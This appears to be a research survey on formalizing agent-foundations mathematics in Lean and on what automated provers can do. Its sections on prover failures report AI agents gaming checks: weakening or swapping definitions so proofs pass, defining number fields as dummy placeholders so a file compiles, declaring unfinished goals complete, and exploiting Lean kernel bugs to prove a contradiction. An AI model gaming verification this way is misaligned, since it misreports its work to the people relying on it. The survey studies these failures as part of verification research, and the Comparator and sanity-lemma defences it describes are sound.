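AIXI can't model other agents like itself, because its mixture doesn't contain environments that are as hard to compute as AIXI. Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced reflective oracles in 2015 to solve this kind of problem. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that can toss coins and consult the same oracle. When a program is tested for whether it outputs 1 with probability above p, the oracle must answer yes if it does, and no if it outputs 0 with probability above 1 − p. In the remaining cases the oracle may answer at random. For example, a program can ask the oracle whether the program itself outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, and then do the opposite of what the answer implies. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time, which is one of the cases where the oracle may answer at random.

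The proof that such an oracle exists uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which extends Brouwer's theorem to maps that assign a set of points to each point. The points are oracles, and the map takes an oracle O to the set of all oracles that correctly answer questions about programs using O. An oracle that belongs to the set it is mapped to is reflective. Applying the theorem requires checking that each of these sets is convex and non-empty and that the map respects limits. The map respects limits because if a program outputs 1 with probability above p, it still does after a small enough change to the oracle.

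A reflective oracle has to answer infinitely many questions, so Kakutani's theorem for finite dimensions isn't enough. One could formalize an infinite-dimensional version, or find a fixed point for the first n questions and then use compactness to pass to the limit. One would also have to define probabilistic programs that can call an oracle whose answers are random. Complexitylib has probabilistic machines, and Milovanov's library has programs with oracles, but reflective oracles need both together.

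### Infra-Bayesian theory

Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesian theory for agents whose environment may not match any of their hypotheses exactly. The agent has a closed convex set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and it judges each option by its worst expected reward over the set. If a coin lands heads with an unknown probability from 0.4 to 0.7, a ticket that pays 1 for heads has value 0.4, and one that pays 1 for tails has value 0.3. The two tickets together are worth 1, since one of them always pays.

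Learning from observations is more complicated than in ordinary probability theory. If the agent just updated every distribution in the set, it might come to prefer a different plan from the one that was best at the start. The theory therefore replaces distributions with pairs of a measure and a number, where the number records the reward the agent would have received in cases it has now ruled out.

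Formalizing this requires a topology on measures, closed convex sets of these pairs, and a separation theorem to show that the worst-case values determine the set. It also requires a minimax theorem, which gives conditions under which an agent that chooses a randomized policy before the worst distribution is picked can guarantee as much as one that chooses afterwards. EconCSLib covers the version for finite zero-sum games, but that version isn't general enough because the sets here can be infinite-dimensional. The definitions are probably the larger task, because later theorems depend on details such as which measures and pairs the sets may contain.

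### Building the theory first

In all four cases, most of the new Lean code would be definitions and basic lemmas. Most research on autoformalization, the automatic translation of informal mathematics into a formal language, deals with one statement at a time, so it is a poor fit for this work. *Theory-Level Autoformalization* (Min, He and colleagues, 2026) argues for translating whole theories, with their definitions, notation, lemmas, proofs and tactics, into one coherent library.

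Min and colleagues describe such a library as having four layers, with Euclidean geometry as the example. The lowest layer contains basic notions, such as points, and their axioms. The second contains notions defined from these, such as angles and triangles. The third contains notation, lemmas and tactics, and the top layer contains theorems such as Pythagoras's. The best method they know of correctly translates 71.4% of the statements in the top layer, but only once people have built the other three. They say that no current method attempts the lower layers and that there is no benchmark for doing so. The only dedicated benchmark for translating definitions contains 86 definitions.

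A formalization of logical induction would first define sentences, worlds and prices, then use them to define trading strategies, efficient traders and exploitation. It would then add lemmas about budgets and holdings, and ideally a tactic that proves most traders efficient. The logical induction criterion can be stated without these lemmas or the tactic, but proving anything from it would be very tedious.

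Alternatively, experts can write a blueprint, a detailed plan that breaks the project into small definitions and lemmas, and have an AI system formalize them in order. An AI system formalized a quantitative version of the prime number theorem this way in three weeks, while people had needed a year and a half to formalize the basic theorem two decades earlier. Min and colleagues object that the faster project could rely on Mathlib for the underlying theory, and that writing blueprints takes experts too long for the method to scale.

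That objection is serious for formalizing all of mathematics by blueprint, but weaker for a single theory. The 2016 paper already defines its terms precisely and gives proofs in its appendices, so much of the blueprint for logical induction exists. AI systems can also write large libraries if people direct them, as Duclaux and colleagues did for program cooperation. In *Tau Ceti*, a new Lean library incubated by the Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative, AI systems write all the code, while people direct and review the roadmaps.

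## How much of this work can automated provers do now?

An automated prover is an AI system that searches for proofs, usually ones that a proof assistant then checks. Researchers have used such systems for three different tasks:

- proving a formal statement that someone has already written, which means replacing a `sorry` with a proof
- formalizing a proof that exists on paper, along with its definitions and statements
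- finding a new theorem and proving it

When people supply the formal statement, the kernel's check is enough to determine whether the system succeeded. A system that formalizes a paper can also fail by proving a statement that differs from the paper's. With a new theorem, someone also has to judge whether it is new and whether it matters.

### Proving a given statement

The case closest to agent foundations is Saitou and Noguchi's Lean logic library. They proved its main theorems without AI, but later left most of the classification of provability logics to Claude, which also restructured the code on provability logic. The two jobs took about three weeks of actual work.

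Saitou and Noguchi explain in an appendix that, beyond the strategy and the formal statements, a person often told Claude how to prove a lemma, for instance by induction on the structure of formulas or on the rules of a sequent calculus. Such inductions rarely need a new idea, but they can have many cases. A logician writing on paper works out a few and omits the rest, but Lean requires all of them. Saitou and Noguchi saw little value in having a person spend time on every case.

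Other parts of the classification are harder. One example is the lemma that no provability logic lies strictly between D and S, two of the logics in the classification. The work would probably have taken longer without an expert who already knew the proof.

Because Claude restructured the code that contains Solovay's theorem, the current version of that proof may include AI-generated lines. The original version does not.

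Proving a statement is much harder when nobody has a proof, or even knows whether the statement is true. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues tested a system called AlphaProof Nexus on such open problems in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*. The system keeps a collection of unfinished Lean proofs. Some agents work on the gaps, and others rate the results to decide which proofs to continue. *LeanMarathon* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system resolved 9 of 353 problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős and 44 of 492 conjectures about integer sequences. These rates, about 3% and 9%, are for problems that people had failed to solve, so they are weak evidence of how often a system can formalize a theorem with a known proof.

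### Formalizing a proof from paper

Saitou and Noguchi also tried handing over more of the work, with a theorem about Goodstein sequences. To build one, write a number in base 2, with the exponents in base 2 as well. Replace every 2 with a 3 and subtract 1. Then write the result in base 3 the same way, replace every 3 with a 4, subtract 1, and so on. The sequence that starts from 3 is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. The one that starts from 4 also reaches 0, but only after a number of steps with more than 100 million digits. Every Goodstein sequence reaches 0, but PA can't prove this.

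The proof they chose extends PA with the ω-rule, which infers "φ(n) for all n" from the infinitely many premises φ(0), φ(1), φ(2), .... It shows that these infinite proofs don't need cuts, then uses ordinals to measure their height. Roughly, PA's proofs correspond to infinite proofs below a certain height, and a proof that every Goodstein sequence reaches zero would have to be taller.

A language model produced code for all of this with no `sorry` and no added axioms. Saitou and Noguchi still don't count it among their results, because a person hasn't finished checking the definitions and statements. They have good reason to be careful with an unprovability theorem, because PA proves no false sentences. If a mistake made the formula for "every Goodstein sequence reaches 0" false, PA wouldn't prove it, and Lean would have accepted a true theorem that isn't about Goodstein sequences.

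*Clawristotle* (2026) describes two projects in which people chose the theorem, fixed the definitions and audited the final statement. AI agents wrote the Lean code, reviewed and simplified it, and sent hard lemmas to Aristotle, a commercial prover. One theorem is that in certain steady states of a plasma (a gas of charged particles), the particles' velocities follow the same bell-shaped distribution everywhere. The other is Grothendieck's vanishing theorem, a textbook result in algebraic geometry.

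LeanMarathon requires less supervision. People give it a paper and a list of the theorems to formalize, in ordinary mathematical language. The agents, which all run on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then work on a single Lean file:

1. One agent splits the paper's argument into lemmas and writes each as a formal statement with a `sorry`.
2. A second agent compares the main statements with the list of theorems. It can report a mismatch but can't edit the file.
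3. Other agents each take one lemma whose prerequisites already have proofs. They first look for mistakes in the statement and try to find a counterexample. Then they try to prove the lemma, and can't change its statement while doing so.
4. If they report a faulty statement, another agent repairs it, using the original paper.

An ordinary program accepts a change only if the file still compiles and every lemma contributes to one of the main theorems. Zhang and colleagues ran the system on two number theory papers from 2026, whose authors had used AI to find some of the proofs. The system formalized all seven target theorems, with 258 lemmas and theorems in total and no `sorry`. Aristotle, working alone, had failed on both papers, leaving the hardest steps unproved after 40 hours on one and 24 on the other.

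| Formalized result | Lines of Lean | Time | Cost of AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady states of a plasma | 10,445 | 10 days | about $6,300 |
| Grothendieck's vanishing theorem | 5,061 | 35 days | about $15,000 |
| Erdős problem 1051 and generalizations | 8,513 | 11 h 38 min | $257 |
| Erdős problem 1196 | 3,988 | 11 h 33 min | $189 |
| Erdős problems 164 and 1217 | 14,592, including problem 1196 | 40 h 43 min | $624 |

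The times in the table aren't directly comparable, because the first two are calendar days and the other three count only the agents' working time on the longest chain of steps that had to be done in order. In calendar time, the project on problem 1051 took about three days. Its cost excludes an earlier attempt that ran for twelve days and failed. None of the costs includes people's time. The number of lines is a poor guide to cost, since the vanishing theorem took half as many lines as the plasma theorem but cost more than twice as much.

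Much of LeanMarathon's work went into steps that the papers skip. The proof for problem 1217 takes about 62 lines in the paper, but the Lean version needed about 84 definitions and lemmas. A calculation described in the paper as routine became about 14 lemmas. The agents also found a gap in the paper on problem 1051. Its proof assumes a lower bound for all terms in a certain range, but the bound can fail at one end. The agents repaired the proof by weakening an earlier lemma.

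### Finding new theorems

Viswanathan, Dimitrov and colleagues (2026), in *Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention*, asked an AI agent how many attention heads a single transformer layer needs to compute a given yes-or-no function of n bits. Transformers are the neural networks behind most language models, and an attention head is a part of a transformer that combines information from different positions in the input.

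The agent, a single copy of GPT-5.6 Sol, found a short description of what a head does. Each head contributes a fraction whose numerator and denominator are linear in the bits, and the denominator is always positive. The answer is yes if the sum of these fractions and a constant is positive. Multiplying this sum by all the denominators gives a polynomial with the same sign, and with H heads its degree is at most H. Computing a function therefore takes at least as many heads as the lowest degree of any polynomial whose sign gives the right answers.

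If the function depends only on how many of the bits are 1, this lower bound is the exact number of heads needed, and it equals the number of times the answer changes as the count of ones goes from 0 to n. A function that checks whether more than half the bits are 1 changes its answer once, so one head is enough. A function that checks whether the count is odd changes its answer at every step, so it needs n heads.

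The agent worked on the theory for 9 hours and 38 minutes without human input. The researchers then asked for a Lean version, which took another 22 minutes. This was very fast, probably because the proofs mostly use polynomials, fractions and finite sets, which Mathlib covers well. The agent read about 142 million tokens, 98.5% of them from a cache, and wrote 0.64 million. The researchers used a ChatGPT Pro subscription.

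Before the run, Viswanathan and colleagues worked hard to define the model and state what would count as progress. Afterwards, they selected the theorems, checked that the Lean statements matched, and reorganized the code. They also suggested looking for a function that needs more heads than the lower bound. In a separate session, an agent found one with 128 bits and, after further requests, one with ten bits.

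The results were new when the agent found them, but two other groups published overlapping theorems at around the same time, one on functions that depend only on the number of ones in the input and one on the function that tests whether that number is odd or even. The agent had no web access during the run, so it didn't copy them. The published record is of a second run. The researchers had already obtained the results in an earlier run, and they repeated it without giving the agent access to the earlier work.

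In agent foundations, AI systems found Mayer's proofs about Kosoy's two ways of describing a text, though a person had posed the question there too.

### OpenAI's manuscripts

OpenAI has produced new theorems on a much larger scale. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that a model generated the mathematical arguments, while OpenAI staff helped prepare the manuscripts and formalize the proofs in Lean. Willison (2026) understood the cost to be under $2,000 for each of the ten problems, and noted that OpenAI didn't say how many other problems it had spent that much on without solving.

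In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid motion. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to find the solution, and formalizing and checking it took another 17. How much people contributed is disputed, because two mathematicians who had been working on the problem alleged that OpenAI had used their data and ideas. OpenAI denies this.

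On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. The company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, and an average result used about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*). About 42% of the main results have a Lean proof (Infobae, *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos*, 2026).

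OpenAI withdrew three preprints less than 24 hours after releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A wrong sign had invalidated an argument in one paper, and the other two depended on it. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, correcting proofs, statements, assumptions and citations. The company says it found the problems in an internal audit, while Infobae credits outside experts with finding the error behind the withdrawals. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable. He worries mainly about those without a Lean proof and expects some of them to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

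A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge compared OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper with its Lean code and found that the two don't match, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks the code does prove a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Still, the Lean check does not cover the argument in the paper, so anyone who wants to reuse a step from the paper has to check it separately.

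It's hard to work out a success rate from the release. Dividing 372 groups by 4,000 problems gives about 9%, but a group can contain several results, and OpenAI published only those it considered significant. Sutherland wants the company to publish the unsolved problems too, which would show what kinds of questions the model can't answer. It is also unclear who chose the questions. Several mathematicians doubt that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of some of them, and suspect that the model posed them itself. If so, the model did part of the research that people did in the other cases. Infobae reports that OpenAI didn't answer *Scientific American*'s question about this. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company hasn't published the prompts either.

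The manuscripts cover some fields close to agent foundations, including mathematical logic and theoretical computer science. One contains a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to approximately solve certain systems of constraints. On 26 October OpenAI also announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a proposed limit on how fast any algorithm can solve certain logical puzzles. Both claims bear on what an agent with limited computing time can do, but neither had independent confirmation when it came out.

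### Where runs go wrong

In the projects that formalized known theorems, a person decided what to prove, and the libraries already contained most of the background. Duclaux and colleagues also had both advantages when their agents formalized program cooperation. The attention agent chose its own theorems, but people had defined the number of heads it was to study.

Automated provers can drift from their goal during a long run, even when people have stated it clearly. In the failed attempt on problem 1051, the agent that repaired faulty statements didn't have access to the original paper. When work on a lemma stalled, it invented constructions that the paper never used, and other agents spent days trying to prove things about them. After twelve days and about eight restarts, the file had 12,910 lines, 26 uses of `sorry` and none of the main theorems. The agents could also give up on a lemma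 if they estimated that its proof would be too long, and they did so even when nothing was wrong with the lemma. Zhang and colleagues then gave the repair agent the paper and allowed agents to give up only if they could point to a specific defect. With these two changes, the system finished the formalization.

When Viswanathan and colleagues gave the agent only a short, vague goal, it made a little progress, declared the goal complete and stopped. They fixed this by telling the agent, in a longer prompt, to keep going and try several approaches. Even so, the agent spent a long time watching stalled searches, repeated an incorrect explanation before correcting it, and proposed a bound weaker than one it already had.

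A prover can also prove a formal statement that doesn't match the intended theorem. In Mathlib, an infinite sum that doesn't converge has the value 0 by convention. The first formal version of problem 1196 put an upper bound on an infinite sum, so the statement was automatically true whenever the sum diverged. An agent noticed this and added the assumption that the sum converges. The same convention could affect a theorem about an agent's total reward over an infinite future.

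Missing background is harder to handle. LeanMarathon can fill small gaps. For problem 1196 it needed a fact about the Dirichlet eta function that Mathlib lacks, and it spent five rounds working out which lemmas would lead to it. But it failed on a larger gap when Zhang and colleagues tried to formalize OpenAI's disproof of a conjecture about distances between points in the plane. The disproof relies on a lot of algebraic number theory, almost none of which is in Mathlib. The system wasn't allowed to assume the missing results as axioms, so it defined a "number field" as a dummy object with placeholder values. The file compiled and passed all the automatic checks, but the part about number fields proved nothing. The run stalled when later steps needed actual number fields.

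More computing power can help, as Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem shows. But a system that has to formalize the background mathematics itself also has to choose the definitions, and it may choose ones that make the proofs easy. In a formalization of logical induction, for example, a very narrow definition of "efficient trader" would make the main theorem easy to prove.

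## How can one tell that a formal statement says what was meant?

A wrong definition of "exploits" can make the main theorem about logical induction trivial. A trader exploits a market if the value of its holdings, over all days and plausible worlds, has a lower bound but no upper bound. Here is an attempt to write this in Lean, where `value n w` is the value in cents of the trader's holdings on day n in world w:

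```lean
def Exploits {W : Type} (plausible : Nat → W → Prop)
    (value : Nat → W → Int) : Prop :=
  (∃ b : Int, ∀ n w, plausible n w → b ≤ value n w) ∧
  (∃ n w, plausible n w ∧ ∀ c : Int, c < value n w)

theorem nobody_exploits {W : Type} (plausible : Nat → W → Prop)
    (value : Nat → W → Int) : ¬ Exploits plausible value :=
  fun ⟨_, n, w, _, h⟩ => Int.lt_irrefl _ (h (value n w))
```

The definition type-checks, but its quantifiers are in the wrong order. Its last line requires a single value greater than every integer, including itself, when it should require that for every c some value is greater than c. No such value exists, so under this definition no trader exploits any market. The theorem that some market is safe from all efficient traders then follows immediately, since even a market that prices every sentence at zero forever is safe. The kernel accepts the proof because, as The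 Lean Language Reference notes, whether a theorem has a valid proof is a different question from what its statement means.

A sanity lemma is a small theorem that is obviously true if the definition is right. For example, a trader that gains 40 cents a day without risk should count as exploiting the market. This is impossible to prove for the definition above, because `nobody_exploits` refutes it. With the quantifiers in the right order, the proof goes through:

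```lean
def Exploits {W : Type} (plausible : Nat → W → Prop)
    (value : Nat → W → Int) : Prop :=
  (∃ b : Int, ∀ n w, plausible n w → b ≤ value n w) ∧
  (∀ c : Int, ∃ n w, plausible n w ∧ c < value n w)

theorem free_money_exploits :
    Exploits (fun _ (_ : Unit) => True) (fun n _ => 40 * (n : Int)) := by
  refine ⟨⟨0, fun n _ _ => ?_⟩, fun c => ⟨c.toNat + 1, (), trivial, ?_⟩⟩
  · show (0 : Int) ≤ 40 * (n : Int)
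    omega
  · show c < 40 * ((c.toNat + 1 : Nat) : Int)
    have := Int.self_le_toNat c
    omega
```

(`Unit` is a type with one element, so this example has only one world.)

A sanity lemma stating that a trader who never trades doesn't exploit the market would have missed the error, because the faulty definition satisfies it too. One needs examples that should meet the definition as well as examples that shouldn't. Even then, the examples can miss some errors. The 40-cent trader gains in every world, so it wouldn't expose a definition that counts gains only in the actual world. Exposing that error requires the trader who collects free shares of a sentence that PA can't decide.

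*Lean Atlas* (2026) lists five common ways in which a formal statement goes wrong: quantifier errors, mismatched definitions, missing or extra assumptions, a substituted goal, and default values that change the meaning. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) describes an error that tests of this kind can't detect, in which the formal statement follows a different convention from the original but every test gives the same result.

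### Four conditions

Jana, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *AIPROVER*, set four conditions for a correct formalization of a theorem and its proof:

| Condition | What can settle it |
|---|---|
| The code type-checks | Lean |
| The proof has no gaps | Lean, by looking for `sorry` and extra axioms |
| The formal statement matches the informal one | a judge |
| The formal proof follows the informal one | a judge |

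The judge can be a person or a language model. Jana and colleagues don't score whether the proofs match, because they know of no reliable way to check. A match matters mainly to someone who wants to verify or reuse a paper's argument. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes code seems not to meet this condition.

A machine can help to compare a new formal statement with one that is already trusted. *SHADOWBENCH* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) turns sanity lemmas into a systematic test of this kind. For each of 178 advanced problems, it breaks a trusted formal statement into simpler statements, called shadows, which together are equivalent to the original. If the theorem is that A implies both B and C, the shadows can be "A implies B" and "A implies C". A new formalization passes if Lean can derive every shadow from it, which rules out statements that are too weak, and can derive it from all the shadows together,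 which rules out statements that are too strong.

The best system Han and colleagues tested, Claude Code with Opus 4.8 and extra Lean tools, wrote code that compiled for 61.8% of the problems but passed the test for only 11.2%. The test agreed with experts in 98.8% of cases. However, the test depends on the trusted statement, and the team had to withdraw one problem because its trusted statement contained an error.

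Without a trusted formal statement for reference, the judge has to compare the Lean with the English. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) used two language models as judges and accepted a translation only if both gave it at least 9 out of 10. On a random sample of 59 cases, this rule agreed with the majority of three human reviewers 54 times. An agent built on GPT-5.2 then translated 227 statements from university textbooks. Its code compiled for 87.2% of the statements, but the judges accepted only 57.7%. Human reviewers checked all 67 translations that compiled but the judges rejected, and found real errors in 54.

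Newer models did much better. GPT-5.2, as the only judge, rejected 54 translations by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, but a further review found real errors in only 4. Claude Opus 5.5 was one of the two reviewers, so this figure may be too low. Textbook statements also mostly use concepts that Mathlib already defines, while many theorems about agents need new definitions.

Research-level theorems remain harder. Jana and colleagues gave Claude Code with Opus 5 four attempts at each of 771 such theorems. It produced code that compiled for 92.2% of them, but language models judged that it had completely proved the right theorem for only 41.9%. With the researchers' own system as a helper, the figures rose to 100% and 79.8%.

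### Why a prover might change a definition

If training rewards a system whenever Lean accepts a complete proof, the system gets as much for proving the wrong theorem as for proving the right one, and the wrong theorem is often easier. Jana and colleagues therefore also reward a match with a trusted formal statement. A complete proof of a statement that doesn't match gets a reward of 0.30, while the right statement with an unfinished proof gets 0.50. But a complete proof of a statement that is merely too weak or too strong gets 0.60, so a system that can't finish the right proof can still gain by weakening the theorem.

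Agents also change definitions by mistake. In *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026), an agent left out a side condition of a proof rule because it came at the end of a long definition. While proving a later theorem, the agent repeatedly failed on the cases this rule produced, and couldn't tell whether the proof was hard or the definition was wrong. Agents that inherit a wrong definition tend to work around it instead of correcting it, so more and more statements come to depend on it.

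Early experiments in *(Auto)formalization is supposed to be easy* (2026) often ended with one wrong definition deep in the code that undermined every main theorem. In *Just Type It in Isabelle!* (2026), Claude wrote proofs without `sorry`, but a review found that it had assumed properties of a constant before defining it. Someone could have applied those assumptions to arbitrary terms and derived a contradiction. Claude hadn't done so, and it fixed the problem after the review.

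### Fixing the statement first

The usual remedy is to settle the statement and its definitions before anyone starts on the proof. Saitou and Noguchi wrote the statements themselves and left proofs to Claude. According to Jana and colleagues, mathematicians supplied the formal statements for Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. In case studies on numerical software, *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026) found that results improved most when experts settled the representations and assumptions in advance. When they didn't, agents silently changed the numerical meaning of the problem.

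Lean's *Comparator*, which checks a submitted proof against a trusted file called the challenge, can enforce such a decision. It requires every definition used in the statement, directly or indirectly, to be the same in the prover's file as in the challenge. It would therefore reject a proof if the prover had swapped the quantifiers in the challenge's correct definition of `Exploits`, but would accept it if the challenge contained the same error.

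A challenge can also leave a definition for the prover to fill in, but then the guarantee is much weaker. In the documentation's example, the prover must define a proposition and prove it equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. The intended answer is "true" or "false", but the prover can trivially succeed by using the Riemann hypothesis itself. Similarly, if a challenge about logical induction left `Efficient` open, a prover could define it so that no trader is efficient. Leaving the market open would be harmless as long as the theorem requires it to be computable, since any market that satisfies the theorem will do.

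Comparator also relies on the kernel. According to *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026), Lean 4.34.0 fixed three bugs that AI testing had found and OpenAI had reported. An OpenAI agent had used one of them to prove a contradiction in two ways. Running a second kernel protects against bugs the two don't share.

*Turing Agent* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses separate AI agents for the statement and the proof. One agent writes the statement and its definitions and compares them with the original text. The statement and definitions then stay fixed while other agents build the proof. Intermediate claims get the same comparison only when their meaning is in doubt, to save computing time.

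The code compiled for 97% or 99% of 143 statements from theoretical computer science, depending on the language model. GPT-6.1 Sol judged only 57% or 62% of the statements faithful, though this is still 17 or 32 percentage points better than Claude Code with the same models. Locking the statement prevents later changes, but if it is wrong from the start, the agents will spend their time proving the wrong theorem.

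Chen and colleagues also report completing the verification of three results from OpenAI's October manuscripts. One of these concerns matrices that detect every non-zero formula up to a given size, over number systems of positive characteristic, such as arithmetic modulo a prime. They explain that they instead verified the version for characteristic zero, which covers the rational numbers, and that its proof relies on a theorem OpenAI had already formalized.

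In a large project, even finding the definitions to check takes work, since the main theorem may just be `theorem main : MainStatement`. *MechAlign* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that collects every definition the statement depends on, leaving out proofs and the contents of Mathlib. A language model then compares these definitions with the informal claim.

They used the tool to review 201 main results from 173 of OpenAI's projects. One manuscript claims that a two-dimensional complex (a shape made of points, edges and triangles) exists, but the Lean statement doesn't require it to be two-dimensional. A reviewer needs only 24 of the 4,550 declarations that the main theorem's file contains or imports to see this. OpenAI's notes mention the omission, but OpenAI's Astra model missed it when given access to the whole project.

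MechAlign has no accuracy figures yet. Shen and colleagues have built a benchmark of 501 statements, but its labels are a model's provisional judgments, which people still have to check. For the 200 statements from the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the informal descriptions come from documentation generated from the Lean code, so a match doesn't show that the code agrees with the mathematical literature.

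### What "zero sorry" supports

Some authors use a complete Lean proof to support broad claims about AI. For instance, Li claims "provable upper bounds on catastrophic outcomes" for a definition whose condition on catastrophes excludes nothing.

Spivack, in *No AI Can Fully Verify Itself*, presents a theorem named `no_total_self_certifier`, which Lean has checked without custom axioms. The argument is the one Turing used for the halting problem. Suppose a program S answers, always correctly, whether any given input has a property P. If there is an input d that has the property exactly when S answers no, S must be wrong about d. The core of this argument takes a few lines of Lean:

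```lean
theorem no_perfect_certifier {Q : Type} (P : Q → Prop) (S : Q → Bool)
    (correct : ∀ q, S q = true ↔ P q)
    (d : Q) (diag : P d ↔ S d = false) : False := by
  have h := (correct d).trans diag
  cases hS : S d <;> simp [hS] at h
```

Spivack applies the theorem to questions such as whether a model is aligned or its output is helpful. That requires a formal definition of each property and a proof that an input like d exists, and the theorem provides neither. Even with both, the theorem would rule out only a program that answers correctly for every input. An AI system could still verify particular facts about itself, just as people can prove that particular programs halt, and answer "don't know" to other questions.

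The abstract of a survey by Spivack goes further, claiming to settle the simulation hypothesis (the idea that we live in a computer simulation) and to characterize machine sentience, with no `sorry` and no custom axioms. It also says that comments about AI are not theorems unless the text marks them as such. To assess such a paper, one can list each theorem's hypotheses and check whether anyone has shown that real AI systems satisfy them.

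### Is checking the statement the easy part?

Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, argues that formal proofs make it much easier for people to supervise AI systems. A person can't read a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that is millions of lines long, but can check whether its one-line statement is right. Miranda adds that a valid proof of a wrong statement is worse than no proof, and that the person has to understand the definitions and assumptions.

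The argument is strongest when the definitions are few and widely used. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, needs only whole numbers, addition and powers. The argument also holds for many research results. For those of Duclaux and colleagues on program cooperation, a reader has to read only ten definitions beyond the underlying library. Half of the OpenAI results that Shen and colleagues reviewed depend on at most 17 other declarations in their projects, although one depends on 1,041.

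Logical induction is harder to check because many of its definitions would be new to Lean, and a mistake like the swapped quantifiers takes up only one line. Still, the definitions would probably fit on a few pages, and sanity lemmas can test each of them. Checking a statement is hardest when there is no precise informal version to compare it with. A reader can compare a Lean definition of exploitation with the 2016 paper, but a definition of trust between agents has no such standard while people disagree about what trust means.

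## Which open problems could be handed to a prover today?

Nobody can ask an automated prover for a theorem about trust between agents while researchers disagree about what the theorem should be. Other problems in agent foundations are ready now, or would be after some preparation. One can sort them by what is missing:

- **Class A:** an existing Lean library has the necessary concepts, or someone could add them in a few lines.
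- **Class B:** the problem has a precise statement on paper, but someone has to build a library of definitions before Lean can express it.
- **Class C:** researchers have not agreed on a statement.

The bounded version of Löb's theorem used to be in class B. Duclaux and colleagues built the missing library and proved the theorem, so it is off the list. Here are eight problems that remain:

| Problem | Status | Class | Reason |
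|---|---|---|---|
| General theorems about modal agents | proved or sketched on paper | A | Saitou and Noguchi's library contains GL and its fixed points |
| DupocBot's two undecided matches | open | A | Duclaux and colleagues have defined all the programs in Lean |
| The best constant for natural latents | open | A | the statement needs only finite probability distributions and entropy |
| Existence of a maximal redund | posed as open in 2025 | A | it needs the same concepts as natural latents |
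| The self-trust theorem for logical inductors | proved on paper | B | no library defines the market or its traders |
| Which hypotheses an infra-Bayesian agent can learn | open | B | the definitions exist only on paper |
| An agent that can approve successors like itself | open in general | C | it is unclear which successors and assumptions to allow |
| A definition of a corrigible agent | open | C | every simple definition admits agents that it should exclude, or the reverse |

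### Ready to state

A class A problem can still be very hard. DupocBot's two undecided matches are linked to the open question of how many symbols a theory needs to prove that it has no short contradictions. A prover could start on them today, but there is little reason to expect an answer.

The general theorems about modal agents are a much safer choice. The one about agents that cooperate with both FairBot and CooperateBot becomes a two-line exercise in modal logic: if GL proves both x ↔ φ(□x) and x, then GL proves φ(⊤). The theorem about increasingly slow versions of FairBot would be a better test, because its original published proof is only a sketch and the prover would have to fill in the rest. Berns's ModalAgents project may already contain some of these results.

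The other two problems in class A are about natural latents, a notion developed by John Wentworth and David Lorell. A latent is a variable that an agent uses to explain what it observes. Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two variables X and Y but explain them with different latents. *Natural Latents* (2025) asks when Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent Bob uses within certain constraints. The answer is that her latent V has to meet two conditions:

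- **Mediation:** X and Y are independent once V is known.
- **Redundancy:** once X is known, Y provides no further information about V, and the same holds with X and Y swapped.

Both conditions can hold approximately. Each error is the information, in bits, that would be zero if the condition held exactly. The mediation error is I(X;Y|V), the information that X and Y still share when V is known, and the redundancy errors are I(V;Y|X) and I(V;X|Y).

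A deterministic natural latent V meets a stricter form of redundancy, in which X and Y each determine V on their own. Its redundancy errors, H(V|X) and H(V|Y), measure the uncertainty about V that remains when only X or only Y is known. A reader of Wentworth and Lorell's work gave the example of a mirror that fogs up and skin that gets goose pimples depending on the temperature. Neither reveals the exact temperature, so the temperature isn't a deterministic latent. But if both change at about the same temperature, then whether the temperature is above or below that point is a deterministic latent.

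Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that whenever an approximate natural latent exists, a deterministic one exists that is almost as good. In its current form, the claim is that there is a constant C such that for all X and Y with finitely many values, some function Γ of X and Y satisfies

I(X;Y|Γ) + H(Γ|X) + H(Γ|Y) ≤ C · (I(X;Y|V) + I(V;X|Y) + I(V;Y|X))

for every latent V. A proof assistant needs only finite sums and logarithms to express this. The maximal redund problem uses the same ingredients. A redund is a variable that X and Y each approximately determine, and the problem is whether there is always one that captures everything the others do. Wentworth and Lorell offered a bounty for it in May 2025.

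### What happened when AI systems tried

The conjecture about natural latents is the best-documented case of researchers using AI systems on a problem from agent foundations. In April 2025 Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof. They found one themselves four months later, published it as *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* and closed the bounty. In another case, AI systems answered Kosoy's question about copying and interleaving.

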